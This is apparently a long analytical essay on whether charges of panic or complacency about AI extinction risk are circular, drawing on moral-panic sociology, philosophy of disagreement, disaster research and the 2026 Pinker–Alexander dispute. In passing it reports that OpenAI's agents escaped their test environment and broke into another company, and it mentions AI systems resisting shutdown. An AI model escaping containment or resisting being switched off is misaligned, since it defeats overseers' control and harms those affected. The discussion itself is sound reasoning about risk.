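Sociologists of moral panic have faced a danger of unknown size before. A few months after the September 11 attacks in 2001, a journalist asked several of them, including Goode and Jenkins, whether the American reaction was a moral panic. They declined to call it one, though they noted it fitted the model in most respects. Garland thinks they were mainly reluctant to debunk the fears of people in mourning, but he adds that nobody knew how large the threat was or whether more attacks were coming. By 2008, books and articles had begun to call the reaction a panic.

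Waiting would help less with AI. Suppose that Hubinger's estimate is exactly 10 percent for the next decade, and that Ann's 0.4 percent covers the same period. If nobody has died by the end of it, Ann will have given that outcome a probability of 99.6 percent and Hubinger 90 percent. An observer who began by thinking either estimate equally likely to be right should then favor Ann's by only about 53 to 47, so ten years without deaths would not show that Hubinger had panicked.

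Goode also lists clues that a panic may be under way. Some don't help with AI, such as the use of words like "terrifying" and "unprecedented", which would be accurate if AI really might kill everyone. Other clues are easier to use because an undecided person can check whether people repeat horror stories that turn out to be false, treat rare outcomes as typical, or attach their own favorite causes to the new alarm. In September 2026, for example, false stories circulated about Coxon's career.

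But these clues are evidence about how alarm spread, and false stories can spread about a real danger. Garland points out that the British scare over satanic child abuse in the early 1990s seems to have been entirely delusional, while ordinary neglect and violence against children are real. Someone who rightly exposed the satanic stories would still have been wrong to conclude that children were safe.

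Goode makes one argument that applies to AI even without a count of past harm. He says his critics contradict themselves by claiming both that nobody can compare concern about LSD with the threat it posed and that the concern was a reasonable response to that threat. Judging the concern reasonable requires making that comparison.

Both sides of the AI dispute can make this mistake. Some skeptics say that any probability of human extinction is a made-up number. They can refuse to act on such numbers, but they can't also say that the public's fear is out of proportion to the risk. Likewise, someone who worries about AI because nobody knows what a superintelligence would do can't claim to know that skeptics have underestimated the risk. They can still argue, without accusing anyone, that a modest precaution makes sense when the risk is so uncertain.

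### Under-reaction and denial

In an interview, Vice's *Mods, Rockers, Folk Devils, Deviants*, Cohen said that his theory "has to produce cases of under reaction too". He mentioned a case of incest that people had covered up and treated as normal for two decades, and said that it needed "a good moral panic". When the interviewer asked whether disproportion defined a panic, he first agreed, then said that exaggeration was a factor but not a requirement, and called it "a sticky point".

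He is bolder in the 2002 introduction, where he complains that the media fall easily for conventional panics but will not sustain one about torture or massacres in distant countries. He suggests that campaigners might deliberately recreate the conditions that made the alarm about the Mods and Rockers so successful, including the exaggeration. People might then exaggerate for a cause that deserved more attention than it was getting, which is another reason why evidence of exaggeration does not settle how large a danger is.

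Not all of his colleagues accept the idea. *The Idea of Moral Panic*, a survey of disputes in the field by David, Rohloff and colleagues, says that Chas Critcher, who wrote a textbook on the subject, would probably regard a "good" moral panic as a contradiction in terms. It also discusses why some researchers hesitate to call public anger at bankers after the 2008 financial crash a moral panic. One possible reason is that they consider the crash a real problem, as they do climate change, and may even think the public reacted too little. If so, they decided how serious the problem was before they chose the label.

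Cohen (2011), in *Whose side were we on?*, argues that judgments of value are built into the idea of a moral panic and that those who study panics have to take sides. That is an honest position, but a reader who has not taken a side can't treat the label "moral panic" as independent evidence.

Cohen calls under-reaction "denial", the subject of his book *States of Denial* (2001). Garland describes denial and moral panic as opposite ends of one scale, which runs from too little reaction to too much. He notes that sociologists have no term for the middle, where people react about as strongly as they should. Anyone who places a reaction at either end must have some idea of where the middle is, but writers on the subject rarely state or defend it.

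So a charge of denial can be circular in the same way as a charge of panic. How badly it suffers from this depends on which kind of denial the accuser means. Cohen distinguishes three:

- literal denial: it did not happen;
- interpretive denial: something happened, but it was not what you think;
- implicatory denial: it happened, but it was not really bad, or there was a good reason for it.

Literal denial is the easiest to prove, because it concerns a fact. Someone who said OpenAI's agents never got out of their test environment would be denying something OpenAI itself reported. Cohen developed the idea to describe the denial of atrocities, which leave bodies, witnesses and documents.

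Interpretive denial, in which someone agrees that an event happened but disputes what it was, is harder to identify because a correct description can take the same form. A researcher who sees the break-ins of summer 2026 as an alignment crisis could accuse the cybersecurity practitioners who blame skipped precautions of interpretive denial. But if the practitioners are right, they have described the events correctly.

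Implicatory denial also involves moral judgment. An executive may admit a break-in and say it was acceptable for the sake of progress. His critics need an argument about how much risk he may impose on other people, and calling his view denial doesn't provide one.

Other writers have applied Cohen's ideas about denial to disputes about the future. *New "Folk Devils," Denials and Climate Change* (Brisman and South, 2015) uses them to examine organized opposition to climate science. Critics of AI skeptics can cite break-ins and tests of what the systems can do, but getting from that evidence to human extinction takes much more inference than getting from measured temperatures to global warming.

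### When a person may discount an opponent

Philosophers have studied the closely related problem of how much weight to give someone who disagrees. David Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, starts with a restaurant bill. He and a friend each work out in their heads what they owe, as they have often done before. In past disagreements, a calculator has shown each of them to be right equally often. This time he gets $43 and she gets $45.

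He would be foolish to reason that because the answer is $43, his friend must have made a mistake and he can ignore her. Her answer gives him reason to doubt the calculation that led him to $43. Nearly everyone agrees that he should become much less sure of $43. But if he had noticed that his friend had drunk a bottle of wine, he could reasonably trust her answer less, because he could know about the wine without knowing the right answer.

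Christensen generalizes this into a principle he calls Independence. A person deciding how seriously to take an opponent's belief should judge it in a way that "doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief". He proposes the principle to rule out question-begging dismissals.

Under this principle, someone worried about extinction can't dismiss skeptics' opinions as worthless on the grounds that the danger is obviously large and they fail to see it. Nor can a skeptic ignore Hubinger on the grounds that only a person in a panic could arrive at 10 percent. Either of them may discount an opponent who has not read the arguments, has a poor record on similar questions, or would lose a lot of money by changing his mind.

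Some philosophers think the principle is too strict. Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey point to cases in which a person has good reason to be extremely sure of something. Suppose Christensen works out the bill on paper, checks it several times with a reliable calculator, and gets $43 every time. His friend then says she has done the same and got $45. Many people feel he should stay confident and suspect that something odd has happened to her. But his only reason for suspecting this seems to be his own answer, which he may not use under Independence.

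Christensen replies that he has another reason to think his friend is the one who is wrong. Two people who check a simple sum that carefully almost never disagree, so when they do, one of them is probably drunk, joking or not paying attention. He can rule this out for himself far better than he can for her. He could have worked this out before seeing the bill, so his reasoning doesn't depend on the answer being $43.

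Before asking which side someone is on, a fair-minded person could list her reasons for discounting anyone's opinion, and then apply the list to everybody. If it includes being paid by an AI company, it will count against a skeptic at Google and also against Hubinger at Anthropic. If it includes "doesn't take extinction seriously", she has assumed that extinction is a serious risk, which is what the skeptics dispute.

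Christensen's reply does little to help people who simply feel certain about AI. He could stay confident about the bill because careful arithmetic is known to be extremely reliable, but no method of forecasting AI catastrophe has a record like that. He himself notes that most controversial questions are nothing like whether two and two make four.

### Kelly's objection

Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, argues against the view that two equally reliable people who disagree should always split the difference. In an example of his that Christensen discusses, two people called Right and Wrong look at the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20 percent. Right reads it correctly and says 20, while Wrong misreads it and says 80. If they split the difference, both end up at 50. Kelly finds it implausible that they should move equally far when one reasoned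 well and the other badly.

In a second example, both people are wrong. The evidence again supports 20 percent, but one says 70 and the other 90, so they settle on 80. Their agreement does not make 80 reasonable to believe. Kelly thinks a person should take account of everything, including the original evidence and the fact that other people read it differently.

Christensen agrees that the original evidence still matters. He says that a rule about disagreement only tells people how to respond to one piece of evidence, the fact that somebody disagrees with them. Wrong has a second reason to change his mind because he misread the original evidence, and splitting the difference does not correct that mistake. Right was not irrational to move to 50, even though the evidence that moved her was misleading. The argument continues, and Christensen (2018) grants that the idea behind such principles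 is "problematic in several ways".

Even if Kelly is right that people who have read the evidence correctly may discount those who have not, this does not excuse the charge of complacency. The concerned would still be entitled to their view because of the evidence about AI, and calling the skeptics complacent adds nothing to that evidence. They would have to show Eve the evidence itself. The same is true of skeptics who think that they have read it correctly and that the alarm is a panic.

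Eve is also in a different position from Right and Wrong. Christensen considers an outsider who can see the evidence and both opinions, and who respects both people's judgment. He thinks she should see that the evidence supports 20 percent, notice that one person agrees and one disagrees, and end up somewhere below 50 percent. So an outsider should neither ignore the disagreement nor simply take the midpoint. When two camps accuse each other of panic and complacency, she still has to look at their arguments about AI.

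### A test for published charges

Three questions separate the circular charges from the others:

1. Is the accuser complaining about someone's estimate, actions or reasoning?
2. Could a person who is undecided about the risk find out whether the complaint is true?
3. If not, has the accuser argued for a view of the risk without relying on the label?

If the answer to the second question is yes, the charge may be good evidence about the person, but it does not show how large the risk is. If the second answer is no but the third is yes, the label is a conclusion, and readers should judge the argument behind it. If both answers are no, the charge is circular when someone offers it as a reason, and otherwise just an opinion.

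The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes skeptics as refusing an "inconvenient truth". The phrase is the title of Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change, and Bregman borrowed it for his essay on AI. It implies both that the danger is inconvenient for skeptics and that it is real. Studying a skeptic can support the first claim, for instance by showing that he earns his living by building AI. But a warning about AI would be inconvenient for him whether or not the danger was real, just as an accusation is inconvenient for an innocent man, so studying him can't establish the second claim. The phrase can describe people whom a separate argument has already shown to be wrong, but it is circular as a reason to believe in the danger.

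PauseAI's remark that most people "will instantly dismiss the idea" of extinction does better on the second question. A researcher could explain the idea to a few hundred people and record how quickly they reject it and their stated reasons. If most of them rejected it within seconds, that would show that their opinions deserve little weight. But people also instantly dismiss a man in the street who says the world is about to end, and they are right to. To call the quick dismissal normalcy bias, PauseAI has to show that its warning deserves more attention than his, and that requires an argument about AI.

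Whether it is circular to say that scientists "are in denial about how hard the alignment problem is" can depend on where a reader encounters the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares, who make it, argue at length that the problem is very hard, so for someone who has followed that argument, the sentence is a conclusion. A student who reads only the sentence learns that Yudkowsky and Soares think the scientists are wrong, but not why. If the student then decides that alignment must be hard because so many experts are in denial about it, the student is reasoning in a circle, even though Yudkowsky and Soares were not.

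On the other side, the writer in Persuasion calls the fear of superintelligence a "fantasy". An undecided reader can't check that description without settling whether the fear is justified, but his three objections to the scenario don't depend on it, so his charge is a verdict. Someone who wants to answer him should explain, for example, why AI might keep improving for long enough to be dangerous, and needn't prove that people who worry about AI are calm.

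The Korea Times editorial avoids circularity more easily because it accuses people of so little. It advises prudence over panic, and a reader can ask which precautions the editors consider prudent and whether those are enough. It doesn't argue that the risk is small because people are frightened, which would be circular.

The writer in Prospect, who was puzzled that Bostrom's old claims should cause a panic now, relies on timing. Eve can look up Bostrom's book and see that some of the arguments are twelve years old. If nothing else had changed, she would have good evidence that the public was responding to the drama of a resignation rather than to new reasons. But AI systems had become far more capable since 2014, and OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company. Even if the resignation alone had caused the alarm, the public might have been worrying too much in September 2026 or too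 little in the twelve years before.

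## What disaster research on normalcy bias can support

PauseAI's charge of normalcy bias sounds better supported than a plain charge of complacency, because researchers have studied how people behave in floods, fires and shipwrecks. Writers who use the term often claim that 70 or 80 percent of people carry on as normal in a disaster. If that were true, people worried about AI could readily use it to explain why most others are not.

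### Where the 70 percent comes from

The figure appears in io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, a popular science article, according to which about 70 percent of people in a disaster display normalcy bias, 10 to 15 percent panic, and another 10 to 15 percent act appropriately. The article lists four publications at the end but doesn't link the figure to any of them. Some later accounts cite the article for a figure of 80 percent, which it doesn't contain. The 70 percent figure appeared again in *Remember, it’s not cool to overreact* (2022), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter about friends and relatives who shrug off Covid and climate change.

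The division into three groups closely resembles one by John Leach, a psychologist who studies survival. Robinson and Higgins (2012), in *When Disaster Strikes*, take ranges from his 1994 book. Sherwood calls the division the "Theory of 10-80-10" in *The last word*. Neatorama's *How to Survive a Disaster* (2015) quotes a BBC article with slightly different numbers.

| Account | Act effectively | Middle group | Lose control |
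|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and Higgins | 10–25% | 65–80%, "stunned" | 10–15% |
| Sherwood | 10% | 80%, "stunned" | 10% |
| Neatorama | 15% | 75%, "bewildered" | 10% |
| io9 | 10–15% | 70%, "normalcy bias" | 10–15% |

io9 does not mention Leach, so the connection is only likely. Another possible source is *Time* magazine, one of the four publications on io9's list. *Time* had reported that at least 70 percent of the people who survived the attack on the World Trade Center talked to others before leaving.

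Neither source measured normalcy bias. A person with normalcy bias doesn't believe the warning, but a passenger who is too stunned to move as a ship rolls over may know that it is sinking. The office workers in the World Trade Center who talked to their colleagues first were trying to find out what was going on. They all survived, so the figure can't show that anyone died because they talked first.

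Leach's numbers are also weak as a count of people who freeze. Leach (2004), in *Why people ‘freeze’ in an emergency*, used witness testimony, debriefings of survivors and official reports on shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies. These are good sources for learning how people freeze, but not how many do, because officials seldom hold an inquiry when everyone gets out safely, and a witness is more likely to remember someone who sat motionless than someone who walked to the exit. Before Leach, J. S. Tyhurst, who described the phases of behavior in a disaster in *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster*, had estimated that a majority of victims were stunned and bewildered.

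Leach (2011) has better evidence that danger makes it hard to think. In *Survival psychology*, he describes memory tests on parachutists shortly before a jump, after landing and on a day without jumping. Before the jump, both beginners and experienced parachutists were worse at holding information in mind and using it. He chose the parachutists before anyone knew how their jumps would end, so the result doesn't depend on a disaster. But it concerns the minutes before a frightening jump, whereas AI risk skeptics have had years to think.

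Researchers who surveyed whole communities found much less helplessness. Dynes and Quarantelli (1973), in *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster*, describe a random survey of people in a stricken area, in which at most 14 percent showed early signs of "disaster syndrome", a short-lived state of shock. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* gives a similar figure, 15 percent, for people who freeze.

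Survivors' own accounts are more mixed. *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster* describes a study in which 125 survivors of disasters in several European countries recalled what they had done. About half said they had reacted calmly and rationally, and the other half said they had acted on instinct. The events had happened four years earlier on average, and most of the interviews were done in groups, so some survivors may have remembered themselves as braver than they were. Still, their accounts don't support the claim that 70 or 80 percent of people have normalcy bias.

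### How people respond to warnings

There is better evidence that people are slow to act on warnings. When Hurricane Carla approached the coasts of Texas and Louisiana in 1961, more than half a million people left, in what was then the largest evacuation in American history. But Dynes and Quarantelli report that 55 percent of the population stayed in their own areas, despite four days of warning.

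People seldom respond to a disaster warning on their own. Researchers interviewed 278 families after a flood in Denver. Of these, 52 percent had first heard of the danger from radio or television, and two-thirds of that group were with other relatives at the time. People then usually look at what their neighbors are doing. In one flood study, only 9 percent of households tried to check the warning with officials. Families tended to follow others in leaving or staying. In places with a long history of disasters, people strongly tended to play down the next one.

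Disaster researchers use the term "milling" for asking other people about a warning before acting on it. According to io9, people usually collect about four opinions first. This is sensible when the alarm may be a mistake, but the delay can be fatal in a burning plane.

People often have reasons for disbelieving a warning. During a chemical fire in Ephrata, Pennsylvania, in 1990, 82 percent of those involved did not evacuate, because workers had learned from earlier experience that such a fire would not affect them. Robinson and Higgins include this case under denial, but they also write that false alarms can lead people "quite rationally" to think that they need not act. A chapter from the US Department of Justice's Office for Victims of Crime describes how towns that receive regular tornado or flood warnings plan for evacuation but gradually stop believing that disaster is close.

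Distrust can have the same effect. When the cruise ship Costa Concordia was sinking in 2012, one passenger did not believe the warning at first because it came from "a dancer and they do drama". The warning was correct, but the passenger's distrust of its source was not obviously unreasonable. Some skeptics similarly discount AI companies' warnings because they suspect the warnings are advertising. Disaster research can't show whether that suspicion is justified, because that depends on the companies.

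Disaster research supports a modest version of PauseAI's claim. Many people don't act on a first warning, and they look to their neighbors before deciding. A campaigner can reasonably expect the same when she warns people about AI. But people respond this way to false warnings too, so she can't tell from their response whether her warning is true.

### Panic is also rare

Dynes and Quarantelli found that panic flight was so rare in disasters that it had no practical importance, although disaster films show crowds screaming and trampling one another. In one flood, 92 percent of the families who were together before the evacuation left together. When people downstream of a failing dam had to run, 23 percent of them helped someone from outside their own group. After one tornado, local people with almost no official help took most of the 927 casualties to nearby hospitals within three or four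 hours.

The 1943 crush at the entrance to an air-raid shelter in Bethnal Green, London, which killed 173 people, long seemed to be an exception. The usual explanation was that the crowd had overreacted to the sound of rockets. *Beyond 'stampedes'* examined 85 witness statements and concluded that only a small minority had misjudged the sound. The others had responded reasonably to a real threat, so a mistake about the noise could not explain the surge.

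People can harm themselves by taking precautions. Researchers examined the records of 1,059 people who came to Israeli emergency rooms during the Iraqi missile attacks of the Gulf War. Explosions had directly injured only 234 of them. Another 230 had injected themselves with atropine, a nerve gas antidote, without having been exposed to gas. Forty had hurt themselves running to a sealed room, and seven had suffocated because they left the filters on their gas masks closed. Robinson and Higgins call this behavior inappropriate, but if the missiles had carried nerve gas, some of the early injections might have seemed reasonable.

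The research showing that panic is rare in disasters examined whether people run wildly from danger and abandon one another, so it doesn't show that the public alarm of September 2026 was reasonable. People can exaggerate a distant threat without panicking in this way, and nothing in the research on floods and tornadoes rules that out. Disaster psychologists also recognize an error in the opposite direction from normalcy bias, called "abnormalcy bias", which leads people to underestimate how well victims will cope.

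### Selection by outcome

In 1991 an airliner landing in Los Angeles hit a smaller plane and caught fire. One passenger, David Koch, crawled toward the rear exit, met a crowd blocking the aisle, and concluded he was going to die. As Sherwood tells it, Koch stood up and walked back toward the front of the burning plane. He found a crack around a door, forced it open and jumped. Eleven people died in the aisle he had left, less than eight feet from an exit.

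His story appears in an article about the skills of survivors because he lived. If he had made the same decision but the door had jammed, investigators might have found his body at the wrong end of the plane and concluded that he was confused.

People judge calm in this way too. If a family ignores a flood warning and drowns, its calm looks like normalcy bias, but if the river stays within its banks, the same calm looks like good sense and most likely nobody studies the family. Researchers looking for normalcy bias therefore tend to start with disasters. Leach, for example, says he wants to know why people die when they need not. Starting with disasters is a good way to learn how to save lives, but it doesn't reliably show how often calm is a mistake.

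An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a region receives 1,000 warnings over many years, each heard by one household, and a disaster follows 50 of them. The households stay calm 80 percent of the time, whether or not a disaster is coming.

| | Disaster follows | Nothing happens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household stays calm | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Household takes precautions | 10 | 190 | 200 |
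| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If 50 of 1,000 warnings are followed by disasters and 80 percent of households stay calm each time, a household that stays calm at every warning will be right 950 times. A researcher who studies only the 50 disasters will find that 80 percent of households were "biased", while one who studies only the 950 false alarms will find that 80 percent were sensible and 20 percent overreacted. Both will have counted correctly, although the households behaved the same way in both sets of cases.

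That record doesn't fully justify staying calm, because people who are usually right can still lose a great deal on the few occasions when they are wrong. The precaution that Ann declined costs 1 unit and halves a loss of 100, so its action threshold is 2 percent. The households should take such a precaution at every warning, even though 95 percent of the warnings are false. If it costs 5 units, perhaps because it requires leaving home for a week, the threshold rises to 10 percent and staying calm is the better policy.

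To judge a household's response to a flood warning, a researcher needs to know how often such warnings come true, what precautions cost, and how well they work. A careful researcher can estimate all three for floods, but not for catastrophe from AI.

### When calm does show poor judgment

Researchers can detect one kind of poor judgment by studying false alarms as well as disasters, and checking whether people stay calm less often when a warning is true or when it is strong. The households in the table fail this test, because they stayed calm 80 percent of the time for true and false warnings alike. Suppose other households stayed calm at 760 of the 950 false alarms but at only 10 of the 50 true warnings. Their calm would be mostly well judged, because they would be responding to something that distinguished true warnings from false ones.

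People who respond to true and false warnings in the same way may have an excuse if every warning is the same siren, because they can't tell which are true. Their response is a fairer test of their judgment when they can see a difference, such as smoke as well as a siren. Some of the workers who stayed at Ephrata later reported that they had been close enough to the fire to get burn holes in their jackets. Staying that close to a fire is much better evidence of poor judgment than the fact that 82 percent did not leave.

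Experiments help as well, because the researcher creates the warning. Robinson and Bridges (2011), in *Survival*, note that real disasters are difficult to study, both for ethical reasons and because nobody can predict when one will happen. They describe a simulated fire in a road tunnel, where people stayed with their cars even in thick smoke. People in a simulation may suspect that they are not in real danger, but at least researchers did not select them for how they fared, as happens when a study covers only people who died.

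Applying the test to AI would require some agreement about which warnings are strong. Forecasters can rank storm warnings because they have records of many storms, but people disagree even about how to rank Hubinger's warning. Someone worried about AI may think it strong because he works at Anthropic and has seen the systems up close, while a skeptic may think it weak because working on a danger can lead people to exaggerate it.

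The table also shows that other people's calm is not evidence about the danger in either direction. A resident of the region knows that 5 percent of warnings come true. If she then sees that the household next door is calm, the chance of disaster is still 5 percent, because 40 of the 800 calm responses came before a disaster. Her neighbors' calm should therefore neither reassure nor alarm her. The same goes for calm about AI, if people would be equally calm whether or not AI was dangerous.

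### Lists of scares that came to nothing

People who accuse skeptics of normalcy bias like to list ignored warnings, such as those before the sinking of the Titanic, Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Skeptics, in turn, list past fears of new technology. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen traces the fear that technology will destroy its makers back to the myth of Prometheus and the discovery of fire. He admits that fire can burn down cities, but says that such myths inflame emotion and ignore the benefits of most new technologies. In a public debate about AI, the computer scientist Yann LeCun recalled that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometers an hour.

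These examples are meant to show that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technology, and so are probably overestimating the danger of AI. But the examples are all technologies that survived the warnings and are now part of ordinary life. The list omits passenger airships, food additives that proved to cause cancer, and pesticides that severely harmed people and wildlife, because the warnings about them turned out to be right. Leaving out every accurate warning makes it seem that warnings are never accurate. This is survivorship bias, and it makes the argument circular, because AI belongs on a list of harmless technologies only if it is harmless.

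Andreessen and LeCun could repair the argument with a complete list of past warnings. Suppose a historian collected 100 warnings about new technologies from old newspapers, without knowing which had come true, and found that 90 were badly exaggerated. She would then have reason to start with some doubt about the next warning. But she would still have to decide which inventions AI resembles, and the rate of exaggeration in warnings about bicycles and novels may be little help in judging a machine that might act on its own.

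A skeptic might also reply that most inventions are safe because governments regulate them, and that existing rules will protect people from AI too. Rules against discrimination in lending, for example, apply whether a person or a program turns down the loan. This argument is reasonable where the rules fit the danger, but nobody wrote consumer law to deal with an AI system that resists being switched off.

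Every warning of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong, but the record would look the same however dangerous the past had been, because nobody would be left to record a correct warning. Repeated failed predictions may still be reason to doubt the person who made them, but they can't show that extinction is impossible.

### Disasters that people prevent

Sometimes nothing happens after a warning because people took it seriously, but the example so far has counted every such warning as false. Writers on emergencies use the term "preparedness paradox" for cases where good preparation limits the damage and so looks unnecessary afterward.

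The best-known case is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent large sums on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Some people remember Y2K as a false alarm, and a skeptic could list it with other failed warnings, but others remember it as a disaster that engineers averted.

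The quiet New Year can't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. Comparing countries that prepared more with those that prepared less is more useful. Some countries, including Italy, had done much less than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least part of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders of the repairs answer that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already corrected. Direct tests are better still. An engineer could set the clock forward on an unrepaired computer and see whether it failed, and the result would not depend on what happened on New Year's Day.

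Prevention can also distort a record of warnings, making them look less accurate the more successfully people respond to them. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 warnings are true. Suppose people respond to 40 of those so well that no damage occurs. A historian who counts only visible disasters will find 10 and conclude that 1 percent of warnings are true, when the real figure is 5 percent. If a precaution has an action threshold of 2 percent, she will advise people to stop taking it, and the disasters will return.

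It is easy to abuse the argument that a disaster didn't happen because people took precautions. If every disaster that doesn't happen counts as one prevented, no warning can ever turn out to be wrong. Someone who claims that a precaution worked therefore has to say what it did and give evidence of what would have happened without it.

The same problem will affect any attempt to judge the AI dispute afterward. If no catastrophe follows OpenAI's pause in training, people who wanted the pause may say it helped, and skeptics may say there was never anything to prevent. To support either claim, someone would have to examine the models and the safeguards.

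### The comparison with February 2020

In his 2026 essay *Something Big Is Happening*, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer asks readers to recall February 2020, when most people were paying little attention to a virus spreading overseas. Within weeks it had changed their lives. He suggests that people who now find talk of AI overblown are in the same position. The comparison is effective because many readers remember how calm they were then.

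Readers remember early 2020 because the pandemic came. In 1976 American officials feared a deadly swine flu epidemic and vaccinated tens of millions of people, but the epidemic never arrived. A different swine flu spread around the world in 2009 and turned out much milder than many had feared. Readers who stayed calm both times have probably forgotten it. Shumer could not have opened his essay with 1976, because the feared epidemic never came. A skeptic could, but would also be choosing an example by its outcome.

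Some outbreaks are hard to place in either list. In 2003 SARS killed several hundred people before health workers stopped it by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. People who remember SARS as a false alarm may do so because this response worked.

The comparison also leaves out how much people could check in February 2020. Doctors had identified the virus and were counting the sick and the dead. Epidemiologists could use earlier epidemics to estimate how quickly this one would spread if nobody acted. Anyone who was calm then could have seen that cases were doubling and worked out roughly what another month would bring. AI systems are also improving quickly, and researchers measure some of that improvement. But doctors understand how more infections lead to more deaths, while nobody has established how many deaths, if any, would follow when an AI system can complete a longer coding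 task.

The analogy works better for the claim that AI will take over office work than for the claim that it will escape human control. Much of Shumer's essay is about office work, and AI systems' growing ability to do that work is direct evidence about the first claim. Like Bregman's examples, it is weaker evidence for the second.

Most people were not worried about Covid in February 2020, and they were wrong. Their mistake refutes the argument for complacency that if a danger were real, everybody would already be worried. It also shows that when a danger grows quickly, waiting until the harm is obvious can mean waiting too long. But a single example can only show that something is possible. To show that AI is more like Covid in 2020 than swine flu in 1976, Shumer would have to identify a feature that AI shares with Covid and that an observer in 1976 could have seen swine flu lacked.

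## Finding evidence of bias without assuming the size of the risk

Nobody yet knows whether AI will turn out like Covid or like the swine flu of 1976, but anyone can examine how a particular person reached a view about AI and how they responded when events contradicted it. This is process evidence, which shows how someone formed or revised a belief and which readers can check without knowing how large the risk is. It satisfies Christensen's demand that nobody dismiss an opponent by relying on the disputed reasoning.

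Four questions work equally well on skeptics and on the concerned:

1. How often was the person right on related questions that events have since settled?
2. When a prediction failed, did the person's views move?
3. Does the person demand as much proof of welcome claims as of unwelcome ones?
4. Can the person say what would change their mind?

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander are good subjects for these questions. Both have argued about AI in public for years, and in autumn 2026 each accused the other's side of reasoning badly.

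### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

On September 20, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reward put-downs and the vote depends on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which his side won, and he did not think anyone had learned much from it.

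Pinker stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the machine that turns people into paperclips. He denies that intelligence is a single quantity and argues that these scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter. On this view, a system could be extremely good at solving problems without wanting power. He does take seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He thinks that talk of doomsday does nothing to prevent these, but that careful engineering would help prevent them if it came with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

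Alexander replied that Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable". He had already accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks, such as claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. This puzzled Pinker, who said he had never publicly criticized Alexander and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

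Declining the debate does not count against Pinker on any of the four questions. An audience vote would have measured who was more persuasive that evening, and someone complacent about AI risk could still have won it.

### The record on settled questions

Alexander holds three old statements against Pinker. The first is from 2019, around the time of GPT-2, when in Alexander's reading Pinker already found it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it was. The second is from a 2022 debate that also involved Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered incorrectly when asked how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. The third is from 2023, when Pinker pointed out that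 the AI systems of the time couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

These statements are not equally good evidence. The guess about simple errors was clear enough to be proved wrong, and it was, since GPT-4 could add two and one. The remark about exponential improvement is harder to judge, because something can improve a great deal without improving exponentially, and whether AI's improvement has been exponential depends on what one measures. The charge about 2019 relies on Alexander's interpretation of Pinker, and Alexander says only that Pinker "seem[s] to have believed" this at each stage.

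Alexander also chose the statements, and an opponent can find foolish ones by anyone who has written about a subject for eight years. A fair test would collect all of Pinker's predictions about AI, including those that came true, and ask someone who didn't know whose they were to score them. Until someone does this, the three statements show that Pinker was wrong at least once about what language models would learn to do, and that he tended to expect too little of them.

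Pinker is not unusual in underestimating AI. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with outstanding records in forecasting contests how likely an AI system was to reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The outstanding forecasters put the chance at 2.3 percent and the experts at 8.6 percent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. Its panel includes computer scientists, economists and people in the industry, so underestimating AI extends well beyond people who call the fear of it preposterous.

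People who worry about AI risk have also made predictions that can be checked. "AI 2027", which Alexander coauthored, made dated predictions in April 2025 about what AI systems would be able to do. Early in 2026 its authors graded the predictions for 2025 and found that, on the things they could measure, AI had advanced at roughly 65 percent of the pace they forecast. At that rate, progress they expected to take 12 months takes about 18. They judged that most of their descriptive predictions were on track. They may have graded themselves leniently, especially on the descriptive predictions, but they published a number that counts against their own forecast.

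So the median expert expected too little of AI, and one of the best-known groups concerned about AI risk expected too much too soon. A reader who heard only about Pinker's trophies or only about the 65 percent would think that just one side had been wrong.

Pinker uses the record less carefully against "AI 2027". In November he noted that 2027 was "about six weeks from now" and that the authors had called it their most likely year. He made this remark soon after quoting a passage in which an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons, so a hurried reader might conclude that the authors expected extinction by the following year. But the passage dates the killing to mid-2030. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI that could match people at nearly all intellectual work.

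A most likely year is also a weaker prediction than it sounds. If a forecaster gives 2027 a probability of 20 percent and every other year less, 2027 is her most likely year, but she still thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the event will happen in another year or never. Pinker acknowledges that the authors' median dates, which they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, were "somewhat longer". If 2027 passes without such a system, that will count only mildly against their forecasts.

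If someone has a poor record of predictions, that is a reason to put less trust in their next prediction of the same kind, and to suspect an error in the same direction. The record doesn't show why the person was wrong. Pinker may have been complacent, or he may have had a sensible theory of intelligence that happened to predict badly. The record also doesn't show that the person is wrong about a different question.

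### Why an error about capabilities does not settle the risk

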